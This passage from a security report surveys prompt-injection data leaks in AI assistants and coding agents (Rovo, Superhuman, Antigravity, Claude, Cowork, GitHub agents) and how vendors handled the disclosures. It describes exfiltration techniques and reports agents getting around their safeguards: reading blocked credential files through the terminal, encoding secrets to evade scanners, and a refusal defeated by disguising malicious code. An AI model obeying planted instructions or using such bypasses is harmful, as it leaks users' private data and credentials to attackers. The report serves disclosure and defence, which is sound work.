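Cato complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, as Microsoft's defences against injection had blocked none of the three attacks. Copilot has also gained abilities such as creating files and running code, and each gave the researchers another possible way to get data out. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* points out that Copilot reads both private data and outsiders' emails by default, so Microsoft can realistically enforce a limit only on these routes out.

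### Atlassian and Superhuman

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across Jira, which tracks tasks as tickets, and Confluence, which holds documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo adds the text of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's site, then opens the address without asking for approval, using a tool meant for reading web pages. If the user returns to the chat later, the user will see suggested changes to the tickets and no sign of the attack.

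Administrators could turn off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation, but this did not stop the leak because the tool that opens search results stayed on. OpenAI's check, which allows only addresses already found in public to be opened automatically, would probably have stopped the leak, because Rovo had just made up the address. PromptArmor found that Rovo also displayed images from outside sites, a second possible way to leak data.

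PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the firm and assigned a case number, then sent nothing further for more than two months despite several reminders. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings in early August. Atlassian may have been working on a fix during that time, but it had not told the researchers or its customers its position on the flaws or when to expect a fix.

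Superhuman, an email service, had a similar flaw. Its assistant could open any web address, so planted text could make it send out the contents of a user's inbox. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* focuses on a second leak, in which a user asks for a summary of recent mail and an unopened message contains instructions. Superhuman let browsers load images only from approved sites, but these included docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. The model produced an "image" whose address was a link to a Google Form, already filled in with the user's emails. When the browser loaded the image, it submitted the form to the attacker. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

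PromptArmor sent its report on the night of Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman acknowledged it that day. On Monday the company switched off the vulnerable features. Paying users lost them for a while, but this protected their email before engineers had a proper fix. Superhuman released a first patch on Tuesday and had patched its other products by 18 December. PromptArmor reported further problems on 5 January, which Superhuman fixed within a week, and the findings came out on 12 January by agreement between the two companies. Superhuman also acted on leaks in Coda, a related document product, that required the user to click a link.

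## Coding tools and desktop agents from Google, Anthropic and GitHub

Coding tools and desktop agents can do more damage than an assistant that only answers questions, because they act on a user's computer or inside a company's code. They read web pages, documentation and other people's programs, any of which may contain planted instructions. Developers often keep passwords and API keys where these tools can read them, in files or in environment variables (settings that a computer passes to the programs it runs). The tools can also run commands and open web addresses, which gives an attacker many possible ways to send data out.

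In *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, Willison (2025) regards coding agents as especially valuable targets now that so many developers use them. He advises developers to let agents access only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that stolen credentials do less harm.

### A poisoned guide in Google Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around AI agents, on 18 November 2025. PromptArmor published *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* within about a week. In its demonstration, a developer who wants to connect an application to an Oracle product gives the agent a link to an online guide. An attacker has written instructions in one-point type halfway down the page for the agent to collect code and credentials and submit them to a supposed visualisation tool.

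Antigravity's default settings barred the agent from reading the file that held the developer's cloud credentials. When its file reader could not open the file, the agent printed the contents with a terminal command. It then put the credentials in a web address and had Antigravity's browser agent open that address. The browser agent may visit only sites on a list, but Google's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it.

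This attack worked only if the developer had set up the browser feature. PromptArmor said it had found three other leaks that didn't need the feature, but gave no details.

Google warned users about data leaks when they first opened Antigravity. But its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for approval, and a central feature let users run several agents in the background. PromptArmor found it "extremely implausible" that users would check every action and keep sensitive data away from the agents. It published its findings without first reporting the leak to Google, reasoning that Google had already said it knew of such risks.

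### Google's "intended behavior" replies

In Antigravity's first days, Google told several researchers that the flaws they had reported were "intended behavior". According to Willison, one of them, P1njc70r, had shown that planted text could leak data through images. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes how deadbits reported a different weakness on 19 November and got the same answer a day later. The security firm Mindgard also reported a flaw on 19 November, and Google closed that report after 48 hours.

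Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) reproduces Google's reply. Google gave the status as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", but wrote underneath that "we already know about this issue" and that only first reports qualified for a reward, with a link to a page of known issues. Google also said publicly that it was working on fixes, as Rehberger noted in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. The label was misleading, because a company doesn't normally work on fixing behaviour it intends. Google was in effect treating the reports as duplicates.

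The page listed two known issues caused by indirect prompt injection. The agent could leak data, and it could run an attacker's commands. The second entry covered only cases where the user had let the agent run commands automatically, and Google asked researchers to report any case where the attack worked with that setting off. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the first entry, which had mentioned only images, to cover leaks "via multiple vectors".

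Google also wrote that the page did not cover Antigravity's browser agent. Willison read the list as including PromptArmor's main demonstration, but it was not a listed issue under the wording Mindgard quotes, so Google might have accepted a report of it.

Both deadbits and Mindgard objected that their findings didn't match the list. Google had instructed Antigravity's model to obey any text inside a particular tag without mentioning it to the user. deadbits found that Antigravity did not remove this tag from web pages, so an attacker could use it to make planted text look like it came from Google. The test only displayed a link and wrote a harmless file, but it succeeded every time the tag was present.

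Mindgard's finding was more serious. A rule planted in a coding project made the agent copy a file into Antigravity's settings folder. The attacker's command then ran whenever Antigravity started, even after the user had reinstalled it. The attack worked with automatic commands switched off, so it was the kind of problem Google's page asked people to report. Late on 25 November, after Mindgard had published, Google staff told the firm that Google had reopened the ticket and passed it to the product team. Google later said it was working on the problem, according to InfoWorld's *Security researchers caution app developers about risks in using Google Antigravity*.

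Google built Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf, another AI code editor, in which Rehberger had reported leaks in May 2025. He found that Antigravity had inherited at least two of them, one through images and one through a tool that reads web addresses without asking the user. He considered them relatively easy to fix.

### The flaw Google fixed and rewarded

Google handled a report from Pillar Security very differently. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how planted text could make the editor's file search run programs. Antigravity passed the search term to a standard utility without checking it. If the term was written as one of the utility's options, the utility ran a file instead of searching for one, and the agent could create that file beforehand.

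The attack worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, which was supposed to confine commands to a sandbox. Antigravity treated the search as a built-in tool and ran it before those restrictions applied. Lisichkin dates the report to 7 January 2026. Google accepted it on 24 January, fixed the flaw on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March.

Google seems to have distinguished between freedom that users gave the agent and protection that they switched on. In March 2026 it was still asking for reports of commands that ran with automatic execution off, according to the rule quoted in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026). The distinction is reasonable, because someone who lets an agent run commands unsupervised has accepted some risk, but someone who chooses Secure Mode has been promised that the agent can't do this. The flaw Pillar found was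 also an ordinary programming error with a clear fix.

But Google didn't apply the rule consistently, since it initially closed Mindgard's report even though automatic commands were off. The rule is also a poor guide to how hard a leak is to fix. Microsoft and OpenAI had begun restricting data leaks through images in 2023, so Google could have done the same in Antigravity.

The image leak still worked in June 2026, when Odson and Morris (2026) used it to steal a test API key in *Faking the Pipeline*. They hid instructions in a web page's title, disguised as an error log with repair steps. Antigravity asked the user to approve a "visual debug token" without showing the command or the destination, and the user agreed. The attack was easier because the user had told the agent to do what the page said. The test still shows that Antigravity loaded an image from an address containing a secret seven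 months after Google had acknowledged the problem. It is less clear whether Google has closed the leaks through the browser agent and the page-reading tool.

### Claude's file uploads

Anthropic's assistant Claude can write and run code in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. In October 2025, the default setting let that code contact only a short list of sites, mostly sources of software packages. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* shows how Rehberger used one of these sites, Anthropic's API, to send data out of the sandbox.

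The interface lets customers upload files to their Anthropic accounts, and an API key determines which account receives them. Rehberger planted instructions and a key for his own account in a document. When a user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude saved the user's latest chat to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes. At first Claude often refused because of the key, but Rehberger got past this by surrounding the malicious code with harmless code.

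Rehberger reported the leak through HackerOne on 25 October. An hour later the report was closed as "explicitly out of scope", with the explanation that it was a model safety issue. That explanation would fit a model that only says something harmful, but not a sandbox that lets files be sent out with an attacker's key, because Anthropic could change the sandbox without changing the model. Rehberger suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account.

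On 30 October Anthropic told the researcher that such leaks were in scope and that it had closed his report because of a mistake in its process. He had already published his findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. Anthropic had corrected its verdict within five days but had not yet fixed the leak.

In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that can open folders on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same route in Cowork. The user connects a folder of property documents and uploads a Word file that supposedly teaches Claude how to analyse them. Hidden text in the file makes Claude send the largest document it can find to the attacker's account without asking for approval. In the demonstration this was a loan estimate containing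 partial social security numbers. The main test used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test.

On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had confirmed that it planned to update the virtual machine, the sealed-off computer environment in which Cowork runs code. Anthropic has since closed the route in Cowork. Its *How we contain Claude across products* describes a program inside the virtual machine that checks every request to Anthropic's interface and rejects any that carries a key other than the session's own. Rehberger had proposed a similar measure in October.

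Anthropic gives no date for the fix, but it was in place by the end of May 2026, when Willison (2026) discussed Anthropic's account as newly published. A personal blog post, rentierdigital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* (2026), dates the fix to mid-February and calls it partial, but cites no evidence for the date. Anthropic's account describes the fix only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether the original route through Claude's chat service is also closed.

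### Credentials leaked through GitHub

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects and lets people propose changes to them (pull requests) or report problems (issues). Its automation service, GitHub Actions, can start an AI agent whenever someone does either. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) showed that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub could leak the credentials they ran with. The data left through GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no outside server. Guan, a security researcher, did part of the work with colleagues from Johns Hopkins University.

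Anthropic's agent reviews proposed code changes for security flaws. Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request, and the agent ran them and posted the project's keys in its public review. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It also blocked the command Guan had used and added a warning to its documentation. Guan pointed out that another command could read the same data.

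Google's agent published its own API key after the researchers added comments containing a fake section of "trusted" content. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337.

GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection, as it removed secrets from the environment in which it ran commands, scanned its changes for credentials and restricted its network access. Guan hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display. Once a user assigned the issue to Copilot, the agent read the secrets from other running programs, encoded them so that the scanner didn't recognise them, and saved them in a proposed change to the project.

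GitHub first closed this report as informative, saying the issue was known and its staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with code from the product showing that GitHub had meant to keep those secrets from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was still looking for ways to restrict.

None of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) in The Register. This matters more here than for a hosted assistant such as Slack AI, because projects can pin their automation to a particular version of an agent. Guan said he knew of some still using a vulnerable version. Their owners have to update it themselves and may not know they need to.

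Not every project was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of a project. Some projects override this default.

### Trust prompts and warnings as defences

Microsoft rejected a report about Copilot Chat, the assistant in its Visual Studio Code editor, by citing a user's choice, much as ServiceNow cited configuration. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a project containing a file whose name is an instruction for any AI assistant to read the file and follow its contents. Copilot Chat included file names in the prompt, so even a greeting from the user could start the attack. The agent then ran a script that sent a file from the user's computer to an outside site. The attack didn't always succeed, and some steps needed the user's approval.

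Tenable submitted the report to Microsoft on 6 August 2025, but for almost a month it missed Microsoft's messages asking for screenshots or a video. On 3 October Microsoft replied that the behaviour was not a vulnerability because it matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. This feature asks users who open a project folder whether they trust its authors, and restricts what the editor does if they say no. Microsoft's position was therefore that files in a trusted folder are allowed to influence what the editor does. Microsoft later passed Tenable's evidence to its engineers, but Tenable expected no fix.

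Developers have long known that running a stranger's program is dangerous, and a trust prompt gives them a chance to stop. The defence is weaker when they have to trust a folder just to use the assistant. Mindgard found that Antigravity's agent never loaded in an untrusted folder, so users couldn't ask it to inspect suspicious code before deciding whether to trust that code.

A trust prompt also fails to protect users if the product acts before they answer. Anthropic fixed three such flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, in its coding agent, Claude Code. In the simplest, the agent read a project's settings at startup and ran an attacker's command from them before the prompt appeared.

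Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware in them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. The malware was designed to steal credentials when someone opened the code in an AI coding tool. Even a careful developer could reasonably have trusted the code because it came from Microsoft.

Approval prompts that appear while the agent works have a similar weakness. Anthropic observed that people pay less attention as the prompts multiply. It also found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of them, though that rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. The company now relies more on sandboxes that limit what the agent can reach.

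Users have to do even more when a company relies on warnings. Anthropic told Cowork's users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", which Willison considered unfair to people who aren't programmers. It also advised them not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, while promoting it as a way to organise their desktops. Following that advice would have prevented the leak PromptArmor demonstrated, but users would have had to give up much of what the product was for.

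### Whether to treat an injection as a flaw

Michael Bargury, a security researcher, argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that prompt injection results from design choices, because vendors trade safety for power when they decide what an agent may do. If they block one prompt and announce a fix, customers feel safer than they are, since another prompt will soon work. He would have researchers share malicious prompts publicly at once, as they do with new malware, and report privately only problems in an agent's architecture.

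Anthropic's first response to Guan supports half of Bargury's argument, because it blocked one command and left others that did the same job. The Cowork fix supports the other half, because it stops uploads to a stranger's account however the attacker words the instructions, so a private report could lead to real protection. By Bargury's argument, Google therefore has little excuse for leaving the image leak open, since that leak is also a matter of architecture.

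Critics also complain that vendors pass the risk to their customers. PromptArmor, writing about Antigravity, said that many AI companies choose a disclaimer over fixing the underlying problem. Guan argued in The Register that customers can't respond to a risk nobody has told them about. Anthropic did tell users of its review agent to run it only on trusted pull requests. The warning was honest, but it ruled out changes from strangers, which most need a security review. The complaint is less fair to Anthropic over Cowork, where the company eventually stopped relying on users to prevent the leak.

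Vendors sometimes answer that an attack works only if the attacker has already broken in. Lumia Security's *The Space Race* describes a report about Antigravity that Google dismissed under its policy of ignoring attacks that require access to the user's machine. The policy makes sense in that case, since someone who can run programs on a computer has other ways to do harm. It doesn't fit the other attacks in this section, which began with a web page, a downloaded file or a pull request.

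A milder objection is that the demonstrations depend on unlikely behaviour by the victim. In *Introducing Cowork, a powerful new tool for your desktop* (2026), on a mailing list at Brookhaven National Laboratory, one member remarked that PromptArmor's Cowork attack required "some contrivance". The user had to download the malicious file and ask Claude to use it, but people do this with ordinary files every day. The same member still advised colleagues not to use Cowork except in careful experiments.
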